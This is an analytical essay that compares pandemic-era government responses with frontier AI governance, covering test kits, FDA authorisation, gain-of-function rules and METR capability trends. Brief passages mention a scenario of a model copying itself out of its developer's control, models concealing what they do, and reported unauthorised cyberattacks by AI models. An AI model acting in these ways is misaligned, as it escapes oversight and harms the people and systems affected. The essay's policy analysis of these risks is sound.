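The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government tasks by whether managers can observe the work and its results. They can see both in a production task, only the work in a procedural task, only the results in a craft task, and neither in a coping task. In *Social sector productivity*, Tavich (2017) applied this scheme to New Zealand's welfare ministry and classified paying pensions as production, policy advice as procedural, helping people into employment as craft, and child protection as coping. The boundaries are loose, since paying pensions also involves catching fraud, which takes more discretion.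 Wilson advised using the scheme "with caution".

Wilson's distinction suggests how soon anyone will notice a mistake. A laboratory finds out that a test kit is faulty when it first tries to use it. An office that licenses AI models can count its decisions, but nobody can observe the disasters its refusals prevented, and a mistaken approval may go unnoticed until the model does harm.

### The test kits and the vaccines

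The American testing failure began with a delivery task. In January 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) assigned test kit development to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the US health department's inspector general, describes what followed. The lead scientist asked for about 20 people with experience in areas like manufacturing and quality control, and got about 13, some of them part-time. The laboratory also needed synthetic viral material to check the kits, but outside manufacturers could not supply any for at least two weeks. Under pressure to move quickly, it persuaded another CDC laboratory to make the material in the same space as the kits' chemical ingredients, although that laboratory normally kept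 the two activities apart because of the risk of contamination.

Staff worked from about four versions of the quality-control procedures, and the CDC shipped kits before it had finished checking the kits. Ten public health laboratories had reported problems by 10 February, days after the kits went out, and 26 had done so by 12 February. CDC scientists eventually concluded that contamination during manufacturing had caused false positives, and that a design flaw might have too.

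The CDC still had a working kit within two months of China publishing the virus's genome. Contractors then took over most of the manufacturing, and in the third week of March more than ten million tests became available. Making the tests was a production task in Wilson's sense, so users noticed the fault almost at once and other manufacturers could help fix it.

A tiny research laboratory at the CDC ended up making a national test kit because the agency had not planned for that work. Its emergency plans included checklists for communications, logistics and vaccines, but none covered developing a test kit. It also had no established process for moving staff to a small laboratory that suddenly needed them. A government could easily be just as unprepared if it suddenly asked a small AI-testing office to examine every new frontier model.

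Operation Warp Speed, the vaccine programme that the US government announced in May 2020, succeeded in delivering vaccines under the same president. The government paid for doses while trials were still running and accepted that it would lose some of the money if a vaccine failed. The FDA authorised the first two vaccines that December. Vaccination started more slowly than federal officials had promised, but few people in early 2020 had expected an effective vaccine within the year.

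### Permission to test

A bad batch of kits caused a national shortage because no other test was authorised. In ordinary times the FDA mostly left alone tests that a laboratory designed and ran in-house. But on 4 February 2020 the health secretary declared that an emergency justified special rules for COVID-19 tests, and from then on a laboratory needed an emergency use authorisation. This is permission to use an unapproved product on weaker evidence than the FDA normally requires. The procedure is meant to make products available sooner, but it added a step for hospital laboratories.

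The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022) describes the next few weeks. The FDA authorised the CDC's test on 4 February, one day after receiving the complete application, so slow paperwork did not hold it up. The agency expected this test to meet the country's early needs and authorised no other until 29 February. Yudkowsky's description of a ban on hospital tests is close but not exact, because laboratories could apply for authorisation. However, many did not know this, and few of those that did could obtain the clinical samples needed to prove that their tests worked. One developer said that the obstacles before 29 February were so great that it could not apply.

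The FDA also did not know how bad the shortage was. It dealt with test developers, not with the laboratories using the tests, and it assumed that dozens of public laboratories were running the CDC's test. On 21 February, after media reports suggested otherwise, the FDA asked the CDC and learned that only seven were. The CDC assured the FDA that these seven and the CDC's own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the nation's needs. Three days later, an association of public health laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. On 29 February, the FDA allowed qualified laboratories to begin testing first and apply for authorisation within 15 business days. By 11 May, 245 laboratories had notified the FDA that they would do so.

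On 16 March the FDA made the opposite mistake. It let companies sell antibody tests, which show whether a person has had the disease in the past, without authorisation, provided they had checked the tests themselves and notified the agency. By the end of April, companies were selling 164 of them. Some did not work properly, and others came with false claims that they could diagnose a current infection. On 4 May, when only 12 had been through review, the FDA required manufacturers to apply for authorisation. By November it had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of those allowed on the market. The looser rule for diagnostic tests had a drawback too, as a later FDA analysis of 125 applications from laboratories found design or validation problems in 82.

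The FDA thus went from too strict to too loose in about six weeks, which fits neither side of the 2021 debate very well. Ngo's view that governments are eager to restrict new technology explains the strictness in February but not the looseness in March. Yudkowsky's view that governments are unpredictably incompetent could explain both errors, but it gives no reason to expect that the FDA would correct the first within four weeks and the second within seven.

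A better explanation is that the FDA had too little information about how tests performed in practice. It could demand proof in advance, which few laboratories could provide, or take the developers' word for it. The National Cancer Institute gave it another option by testing antibody kits in its own laboratories, and by early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for these kits lacked adequate performance data. One FDA official said that, to the agency's knowledge, the government had never before formally tested such products and used the results to regulate them. An AI regulator that relied on companies' own test results would also have too little information about how their systems perform, so a testing body such as CAISI is more valuable than its size suggests.

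The two fields differ most in workload. The FDA's microbiology staff normally handled about 100 test applications a year, but in spring 2020 they received more than 100 emergency requests a month. One lead reviewer estimated that 80 per cent needed revision. Developers' experience made a large difference. Among those who answered the HHS Office of Inspector General's survey, 20 of the 22 who had taken products through both the emergency and the ordinary process got their first COVID-19 test authorised, compared with 64 of the 159 who had no experience of either.

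A licensing scheme limited to frontier models would receive a few applications from companies with large legal and technical staffs, so a flood of this kind is unlikely. Decisions could still be slow, since each application would be far more complicated than one for a test kit, and delays have been a problem for export licences too. A safe AI model is also much harder to define than a good virus test.

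In March 2020, the FDA offered commercial makers of diagnostic tests a shortcut that let them sell before authorisation, but few took it. At least one company that did found that insurers would not pay for an unauthorised test. Authorisation also gave makers some protection from lawsuits. Companies may therefore seek permission willingly when it brings them customers or legal protection. AI companies might likewise seek a licence willingly if, for example, government departments bought only licensed models.

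### Too much caution or too little

The FDA was too cautious in February, while critics of AI governance mostly fear that governments will do too little. The FDA blocked useful tests for weeks during an emergency, which did great harm but showed that it could hold back a product.

It is less clear whether an AI regulator would want to. The usual explanation for the FDA's caution is that officials are blamed when an approved product hurts identifiable patients, but seldom when a delay hurts people who never learn that a better product existed. AI could reverse these incentives. Delay would hurt a few rich companies that can complain loudly, and it may be hard to trace harm back to one mistaken approval. Officials would then be in much the same position as financial regulators before 2008. The testing episode therefore supports Ngo on what regulators are able to do, but leaves open whether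 they would want to do it.

It also matters whether a decision that looks too cautious really was a blunder. In March 2021 Denmark stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of blood clots, and in April it dropped the vaccine from its programme. Several other European countries also suspended it. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger whose COVID-19 posts had many readers in the AI-safety community, called the countries that suspended it "ludicrously stupid several times over". He argued that the number of clots was no higher than one would expect without the vaccine, and that the vaccine would have been well worth taking even if it had caused every clot and all had been fatal.

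In a later forum argument about government competence, one participant defended the Danish decision. Denmark had few COVID-19 deaths at the time, loose restrictions and plenty of other vaccines, and its officials calculated that it was better off using those. The participant had not checked the figures closely but saw no obvious error. Scientists have since accepted that the vaccine occasionally causes dangerous clots.

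A simple calculation shows why other vaccines matter so much. Let *c* be the chance that the vaccine causes a serious clot, *h* the weekly chance that an unvaccinated person develops equally serious COVID-19, *e* the share of that risk the vaccine removes, and *w* the number of weeks until another vaccine is available. Waiting is safer for that person if

*e* × *h* × *w* < *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clot risk is 1 in 50,000, the vaccine removes 80 per cent of the COVID-19 risk, and another vaccine will arrive in four weeks. Waiting is then safer if the weekly risk of serious COVID-19 is below 1 in 160,000. If no other vaccine will arrive for a year, waiting is safer only if the weekly risk is below about 1 in 2 million, a level that would be rare in the middle of a pandemic. Mowshowitz's comparison is therefore strong for a country with no other vaccine to offer, but much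 weaker for Denmark in spring 2021.

The formula leaves out some harms. People who wait can infect others, and another participant in the argument recalled that vaccinations had dipped after the suspensions. The same person thought such details hardly mattered beside governments' larger failures, such as not running early trials that deliberately infected volunteers to test vaccines sooner. That is a reasonable complaint about priorities, but anyone counting blunders still has to check whether each one was a blunder. A regulator that holds back an AI model could easily look foolish in the same way. The harm from the delay depends mostly on what people can use in the meantime, and may be small if a slightly older model does nearly the same job.

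### Advice and rulemaking

The reversals on masks were failures of analysis and communication. At the end of February 2020 the US Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks, and on 3 April the CDC recommended cloth face coverings. In May 2021 the CDC said that vaccinated people could go without masks in most places, then partly reversed this in July as the Delta variant spread. Advice should change with the evidence, and the evidence on spread by people without symptoms did change. But the early message caused lasting trouble because its claim that masks would not protect the public was hard to reconcile with its claim that health workers badly needed them.

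Officials who set thresholds for AI models will have to revise them in public too. If they call a model harmless even once to prevent alarm, people will have less reason to believe the next assessment.

Rulemaking played a smaller part in the pandemic response than it would in AI governance. The FDA changed its testing policy mostly through guidance documents, which an agency can issue much faster than a binding rule. Where an agency did write a major binding rule, the main obstacle was the courts rather than drafting. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety regulator, used an emergency power to write a rule in about two months requiring large employers to have their staff vaccinated or regularly tested. It issued the rule in November 2021, and the Supreme Court blocked it the following January.

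The FDA's guidance also shows the problem with frequent revision. By the end of May 2020 the agency had revised one of its application templates six times. A laboratory could run its experiments according to one version, then have to repeat them to satisfy a newer one issued before its application was reviewed. In the HHS Office of Inspector General's survey, 65 per cent of developers said that adapting to changing requirements had been at least somewhat challenging. AI regulators will have the same trouble. AI is progressing so quickly that detailed rules will soon be out of date, but constant updates will confuse the companies that must follow them. Those companies do, however, have more staff to keep track of changes than a hospital laboratory does.

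### The same sorting for AI

The table sorts the main tasks of frontier AI governance in the same way. This is a simplification, since most of the tasks require more than one capacity.

| Task | Main capacity | What officials can see | Nearest pandemic episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds for dangerous models | Analytical | The rule, but not the harm it prevents | Mask advice |
| Testing models | Analytical and delivery | Test results, but not the dangers that the tests missed | Government checks of antibody tests |
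| Granting licences | Regulatory | Decisions, but not the disasters averted | FDA test authorisation |
| Tracking chips | Regulatory and coordination | Seized shipments, but not successful smuggling | None close |
| Handling incidents | Coordination and delivery | The response, and often the damage | The faulty test kits |

Almost none of this work involves large-scale production or distribution, and officials can do much of it before an emergency, for instance by reviewing a model before its release. In both respects, AI governance looks easier than pandemic response.

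Learning from mistakes looks harder in AI governance than in pandemic response. Bad test kits failed within days and bad antibody tests within weeks, and in both cases people outside the agency complained. Most of the AI tasks are what Wilson calls procedural or coping tasks, whose outcomes are hard to observe. A testing office could overlook a dangerous ability in one model after another and seem to be doing well because nothing had gone wrong yet. The FDA corrected course only after obvious failures, and an AI regulator may not see any until the harm is serious.

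### An emergency that AI helped to cause

Incident response is the part of AI governance that most resembles pandemic response, and governments had a trial of it in October 2026. It involved PHP, a programming language that runs some 70 per cent of websites. As Whittaker explained in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026), researchers had found several bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. In 2026 another group, helped by AI, worked out how to use a pair of flaws to take over web servers. According to Constantin's *A structural failure* (2026), the non-profit PHP Foundation admitted that it had known about one of the flaws since 2024 and had stalled for months. It asked the companies that depend on PHP to pay for better security. Like the CDC's small laboratory, the foundation lacked the resources for a job on which the whole country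 relied.

PHP's maintainers released fixes on 21 October. The same day, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defence, told organisations to install them immediately, though it had not yet seen any attacks (gHale, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*, 2026). The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, issued its own advisory (NSA, 2026). On 26 October CISA confirmed that attackers were trying to use the flaws and ordered all federal civilian agencies to fix them by that Thursday (Greig, *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, 2026). Greig also reported that dozens of governments and businesses had taken websites offline. Britain took down 32 government services, mostly as a precaution (Dowling, *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped*, 2026).

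This was fast compared with February 2020. Governments warned the public on the day the fix appeared and closed their own sites, accepting the immediate disruption. Their problem was also much easier, because a remedy existed from the start, anybody could download it, and no official had to approve it first. CISA could give orders only to federal agencies, so private website owners had to do most of the work. By 27 October, public and private operators together had patched more than 10 million of about 42 million PHP services on the internet, roughly a quarter. Small organisations probably found it harder to keep up, since *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) notes that the ability to respond quickly may depend heavily on size.

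In 2020, the FDA did not know how many laboratories were running the CDC's test. In October 2026, it was similarly unclear how many federal systems used PHP, and CISA had to tell organisations to start by listing the machines that used it.

The feared mass hacking had not happened by the end of October. It is hard to credit governments for that, because the flaws also turned out to be difficult to exploit, and working attack code was scarce in the first days. By December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) was asking whether the alarm had been an overreaction. After successful emergency work, there is often no way to tell whether it prevented a disaster or whether none would have happened anyway.

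Nobody regulated an AI model in this episode, so it offers little evidence about licensing, but it shows that AI can create emergencies in which governments have days to act. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how researchers disclose software flaws, compared the episode to the 2008 discovery of a serious flaw in the internet's address system, which also required many organisations to coordinate their fixes. In *PHP2Shell* (2026), she predicted many more such cases as people use AI to search widely used code.

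### Plans for when prevention fails

Cybersecurity agencies already had a routine for the flaws in PHP. They could look up a severity score, list the flaws in a standing catalogue and set a deadline, and everybody knew who had to write the fix. As Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), other kinds of AI incident have no comparable routine. AI companies' safety policies describe how each company will test its models and when it will hold one back, but they contain much less about what companies, cloud providers and governments would do together if a dangerous model got out anyway. In one of Mengesha's examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody can tell how serious the situation is.

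The proposed explanation is economic. Everyone benefits when a company prepares for shared emergencies, but the company bears the cost, so each company prepares too little. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could pay into a common fund to avoid a climate disaster. Contributions collapsed when players did not know how much money was needed.

Pandemic governance is one model for a remedy. Under the International Health Regulations, states must report certain outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time, so that others learn of a threat before anyone fully understands it. Nuclear safety provides another model, a standard scale for classifying accidents. For AI, Mengesha proposes a public register of responses to imagined emergencies. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and companies, infrastructure operators and government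 agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the register could then look for gaps and conflicting plans. A company with a good plan might get access to public computing resources, and one that failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met could forfeit a bond.

COVID-19 gives some reason to doubt how much this would achieve. The reporting rules were in force in January 2020, but most governments did little with the warning they received. The CDC's written plans left out the production of test kits, on which the early American response came to depend. An AI register would probably have similar omissions, since planners can only prepare for emergencies they have imagined. Mengesha's proposal is more demanding than the health rules because it includes commitments to act as well as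 to notify, and it would help most if the participants practised their plans. A rehearsal of test-kit production in 2019 might have shown the CDC that it had given nobody the staff to do it.

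## Does more time produce better policy?

Governments have more time to write rules for AI than they had to respond to COVID-19. Shah argued in 2020 that, because of this difference, a two-month delay that would be disastrous with a virus would hardly matter if decisions about AI stretched over several years. But AI keeps changing while officials deliberate, so the effect of a delay depends on how much AI changes in that time. Governments also had years to deal with some biological risks, such as gain-of-function research, and the extra time did not obviously lead to better policy.

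### Counting doublings

A decision can be slow by the calendar and still be fast relative to the problem, or the reverse. When a problem grows exponentially, a convenient measure of relative speed is the number of doublings that pass during one decision:

*n* = *T* / *d*,

where *T* is the time the decision takes and *d* is the time the problem takes to double. Over that period the problem grows by a factor of 2 to the power *n*.

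Early in 2020, infections in many countries doubled about every three days while people went about their lives as usual. At that rate, a two-month delay allows 20 doublings, enough to turn one infection into about a million. This is an upper limit, because growth slowed once people began to avoid each other.

An 18-month delay in AI policy is roughly as long as the gap in American chip-export rules that followed the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule (see *Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026*). In that time, AI capability would grow about sixfold if it doubled every seven months (2.6 doublings), or 23-fold if it doubled every four months (4.5 doublings). The AI delay is nine times as long as the pandemic one, but the problem grows far less during it.

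These figures depend on what "AI capability" means. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure, which comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Researchers give an AI agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimate how long a human expert would need for each. They fit a curve relating that time to the agent's chance of completing the task. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. It measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes.

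The seven-month doubling time comes from the original data for 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports faster progress since 2023, giving METR's current estimate of the doubling time as about 129 days (95 per cent confidence interval 104 to 158). At that rate, task length would double about 4.2 times over an 18-month gap, so the best models could handle tasks some 19 times as long at the end as at the start.

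The trend is less certain than that interval suggests, because the main tool for measuring this kind of progress is reaching its limit when officials most need it. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it has no time-horizon estimate for several 2026 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. When it introduced the larger task set, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

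Progress may also have sped up again. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

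Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of a general capability index have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

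The index does not measure time horizons, but if their growth sped up in the same proportion, the doubling time would fall to about 65 days, and an 18-month gap would span 8.5 doublings. This may overstate the change, since the 129-day estimate could already include some of the faster progress. With the lower figure of 1.4, the gap would span about six doublings.

| What doubles | Doubling time | Delay | Doublings | Growth during the delay |
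|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early COVID-19 infections | 3 days | 2 months | 20 | about 1,000,000-fold |
| AI time horizon, trend for 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 18 months | 2.6 | 6-fold |
| AI time horizon, if it doubles every four months | 4 months | 18 months | 4.5 | 23-fold |
| AI time horizon, trend since 2023 | 129 days (104 to 158) | 18 months | 4.2 (3.5 to 5.3) | 19-fold (11 to 39) |
| The same trend at twice the speed | 65 days | 18 months | 8.5 | about 360-fold |

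In every row, the AI delay spans fewer doublings than the two months that governments lost in 2020. AI would take seven years to reach 20 doublings at the current rate, and three and a half at twice that rate. But some pandemic delays were much shorter. In February 2020 the FDA took 25 days, or about eight doublings of the virus, to let qualified laboratories use their own tests before authorisation. If AI progress has doubled in speed, an 18-month gap in AI rules spans about as many doublings as the testing delay that Yudkowsky cited as an example of government incompetence.

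Calendar time still matters because agencies hire staff, consult the public and defend their rules in court at much the same pace whatever they regulate. Ordinary rulemaking can be done in eighteen months, but almost never in two. Officials working on AI can therefore do careful work that nobody had time for in February 2020. But a rule they draft for today's models will first apply to much more capable ones.

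### What a doubling costs

Harm follows infections more closely than it follows the length of tasks that AI models can complete. When infections double, the number of people who will die roughly doubles, and it rises faster still once hospitals are full. When task length doubles, models become more capable, often in useful ways, and the harm depends on who uses them, what they use them for and whether the safeguards work. Harm might barely increase over several doublings and then jump when models gain a particular dangerous ability, such as running a long cyberattack without help.

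Suppose, for illustration, that this point is four doublings away. A delay of 3.5 doublings would then do little harm, but with a delay of 4.2 the danger would arrive before the rule. Given the uncertainty in METR's estimate, the same 18 months could amount to either. Officials responding to the virus at least had reason to think that more people would die with each week of delay, whereas a delay in regulating AI can appear harmless until there is no time left to act before the danger arrives.

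Infections can also fall if people meet less often, because each case then leads to fewer than one new case. A halt to AI development would only stop capabilities from growing further, leaving existing models as capable as before. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), nobody can recall every copy.

### Feedback and prevention

COVID-19 deaths gave governments feedback within weeks. People typically died about three weeks after infection, and early in the pandemic infections doubled about every three days, so they could grow more than a hundredfold before the first deaths from a given day's cases. Still, a government that imposed a lockdown could usually tell within a month or so whether deaths had begun to fall.

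The gravest AI risks may give no such signal in time. If a model conceals what it is doing, or if the first serious failure is irreversible, officials will have no chance to correct their policy. Lesser failures do happen, and the Washington Examiner article lists cyberattacks that OpenAI and Anthropic models carried out without permission. It calls for a legal duty to report AI incidents so that the government does not have to rely on companies' goodwill. Such reports would help regulators learn which safeguards fail, but a safeguard that works on one model may not work on a more capable successor.

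Test results could partly replace a death count, but experts can disagree about what the results mean. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also wrote that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

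AI governance also has a harder aim, which is to prevent the worst harms altogether. Governments responding to COVID-19 had to limit a harm that was already under way, and a lockdown that came two weeks late still saved lives. If an AI harm is irreversible, a late rule may be useless. Politicians would also have to impose the burdens of regulation before anyone could identify a victim.

Shah was hopeful partly because people could learn from failures in weaker systems and so prevent disasters. He had a good case that this makes lockdowns and test shortages a poor guide to AI. By the same reasoning, the rules on dangerous pathogen research, which governments had many years to write, are a better guide, since they are meant to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

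### The rules on gain-of-function research

The dispute began in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had made a form of H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between mammals. A US advisory board at first opposed publishing his paper, according to *Caring, the problem within*, an essay by the virologist Wain-Hobson for the campaign group Biosafety Now. Ten days later, three senior officials of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, defended the work in the Washington Post. The board later changed its mind. Wain-Hobson thinks many of his colleagues kept quiet because they or their collaborators depended on NIH money.

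In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or contagious. NIH ended the pause in December 2017. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that proposals for such experiments would go through an additional review before NIH decided whether to fund them.

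Soares argued in 2022 that governments could have ended much of this research by withdrawing their money. The United States had already withdrawn some of its funding for three years, without a pandemic to prompt it, before deciding to resume. Officials were able to stop, but after 2017 they lacked the will, and COVID-19 did not change that at first. American policy on funding this research was stricter in 2015 than in 2021, when the pandemic had already killed millions.

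The next government-wide policy came in May 2024, more than four years after the virus appeared. *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gave institutions a year to prepare, until 6 May 2025. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to replace the policy.

Agencies carried out part of that order almost at once. NIH issued its first notice two days later and another in June, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and would suspend all other such projects at least until a new policy was in place. The order allowed 120 days to write that policy, but the administration didn't release it until 28 July 2026, almost 15 months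 after the order.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that aim at, or carry a substantial risk of, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and re-creating an extinct one. A new independent body must review projects that only have the potential for such an outcome, normally within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years.

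A ban on privately funded work would need an act of Congress. For now, the policy requires institutions that take federal money to report any such work every year, and only strongly encourages other institutions to follow similar procedures. It also permits people to design pathogens purely on a computer, unless the work involves a country or organisation of concern. The restrictions begin when a researcher plans to make or modify the organism.

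Much of this had not been implemented by autumn 2026, so most of the actual restriction still came from the 2025 suspension. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance, and universities had until mid-January 2027 to form their own review committees. In September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed all the flagged research as paused until NIH had established its own requirements. A wider overhaul of laboratory safety was also still in draft, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October.

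That suspension covered 40 projects, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the controversy. About half concern tuberculosis, which is unlikely to cause the next pandemic because it spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter oversight, said the new policy might prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious disease.

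The ASM, a professional society for microbiologists, made a related complaint in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. It argued that the broad categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks, and that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead.

The government could stop grants within weeks, but 15 years after Fouchier's talk it still had no definition of dangerous research that scientists could apply with confidence. It kept starting over, and the 2026 policy replaces documents from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. An AI regulator might likewise find it much easier to order a halt than to define which models are too dangerous to build. More time would help only if successive governments used it to improve the same rules.

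### Preparedness and the Pandemic Agreement

Soares also complained that governments had put no serious money into measures such as vaccine infrastructure. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, and its science adviser compared the plan to the Apollo programme. Congress never provided anything close to that amount. The government had already spent enormous sums on COVID-19 and put off other priorities. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth almost $500 million, to develop vaccines based on mRNA, the technology behind the first two COVID-19 vaccines authorised in the United States.

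A year later, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* described the American public health sector as "hollowed-out". A former senior health official under Trump told Axios that the number of laboratories doing this kind of risky research had grown despite the political backlash. The same official believed that AI and biotechnology gave the country a better chance against a pandemic than it had in 2020. The health department insisted that it was fully equipped for new threats. Better technology may help, but the country would still need a system that can make and distribute the vaccines.

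Some useful preparations are cheap. In September 2026, *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (Tabarrok, 2026) was still recommending measures such as monitoring wastewater, developing libraries of vaccines in advance and planning trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Tabarrok, an economist, does not trust the authorities to move quickly in a crisis, so he recommends public triggers for action and resources set aside beforehand. A similar approach could work for AI, because a rule that takes effect when a model reaches a measured level of ability would not depend on politicians noticing the danger at the right moment. Experts would need to be able to apply the threshold more consistently than METR and Anthropic applied Anthropic's own.

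The main international result was the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Organization's member states adopted in May 2025 after more than three years of negotiation. Chatham House, a London international affairs institute, finds that critical guidance is missing or non-binding, including on fair access to vaccines and lasting finance for preparedness. The members also put off one of the hardest questions, what countries should get in return for sharing samples of a new pathogen. They left it to an annex that they had to adopt before the agreement could open for signature. The United States stayed out of the final negotiations because Trump had ordered its withdrawal from the organisation in January 2025.

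### What remains of Soares's argument

Soares was mostly right in October 2022 that the pandemic had led to little policy of the kind he wanted. But the US government has since stopped funding dangerous gain-of-function research, so his main example is out of date and "almost nothing" is too strong a description of the record in 2026.

A weaker version of his pessimism is still defensible. Preparedness has advanced far less than the funding ban, the ban still doesn't cover private research, and another president could reverse it. Wain-Hobson complains that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed the American lead. He also writes that the breakthrough came from "a most unexpected quarter", meaning Trump's order, and followed a change of leadership at NIH. If the policy depended on who won an election, it is poor evidence that governments reliably learn from disasters.

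Success in restricting pathogen research does not show that AI will go the same way. Joe Borelli, the former New York City politician who wrote the Washington Examiner article, approves of the funding ban but rejects "that same extreme approach" for AI companies. He prefers speed limits and brakes, and an attempt to reach an agreement with China. Wain-Hobson expects little control over AI because so many people have invested in it. Both views fit Soares's point that AI has much stronger economic interests behind it than pathogen research does.

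Shah's point about time can explain why a government that failed in March 2020 might still manage AI, but it doesn't address Soares's argument, which was about the years after the emergency. Officials deciding whether to renew a virology grant in 2022 were not racing infections that doubled every three days. They had plenty of time by either measure, and stopping a grant required no factory or new technology. A lack of time therefore cannot explain why the same government did so little about risky research between 2021 and 2023.

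The slow pace of that policy is also a warning about AI. The World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic in March 2020, more than six years before the American policy of July 2026. At METR's current rate, AI time horizons would double 18 times in that period, almost as many times as infections could have doubled in the two months that governments lost. Officials have more time to respond to AI than they had with the virus, but they lose most of that advantage if they treat AI as a matter for ordinary preventive policy.

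An optimistic reply is that governments may have been slow with pathogens because nothing forced them to hurry, whereas the release of new AI models every few months could keep their attention on AI. The history of chip controls is a better test of this than virology.

### When crises lead to governance

Policy can become harder to make as time passes after a disaster, because people stop paying attention. Chatham House examined three crises to find out when crises lead to lasting international rules, and identified four factors. People have to see the event as a shared crisis instead of an isolated failure. Someone needs accepted authority to act quickly, and institutions or procedures for doing so must already exist. Finally, enough of the important players need a reason to keep the reforms once the emergency is over.

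The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions best. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so their governments had similar reasons to cooperate. Experts understood how the panic spread. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed. The reforms that followed included the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and Basel III, an international set of rules on how much capital banks must hold. Regulators also began to score the largest banks on their importance to the world economy. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements, which is the kind of trigger that Tabarrok recommends for pandemics. Chatham House acknowledges that people still dispute how successful the response was, and that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them.

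In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher stopped it that evening by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyber crises and gave technical experts a leading role. Little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

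COVID-19 was a far larger disaster than either, but it did less for international governance than the financial crisis did. Countries argued over where the virus came from, expertise became a political issue, and governments competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization had no power to enforce anything and was already weak when the pandemic began. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is least likely to produce good governance when its origins are disputed and people can blame a particular country or group.

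Three cases cannot show which of four factors matters most, especially since the analysts knew how each case ended. The comparison is still a useful correction to the idea that a big enough warning shot will lead to action. An AI disaster could easily resemble COVID-19. Investigators might disagree about whether an AI system caused it, the United States and China might suffer very unequally, and each might accuse the other. A narrow technical incident would probably be easier to handle, as WannaCry was and as the PHP flaws were in October 2026, but it might change only domestic policy.

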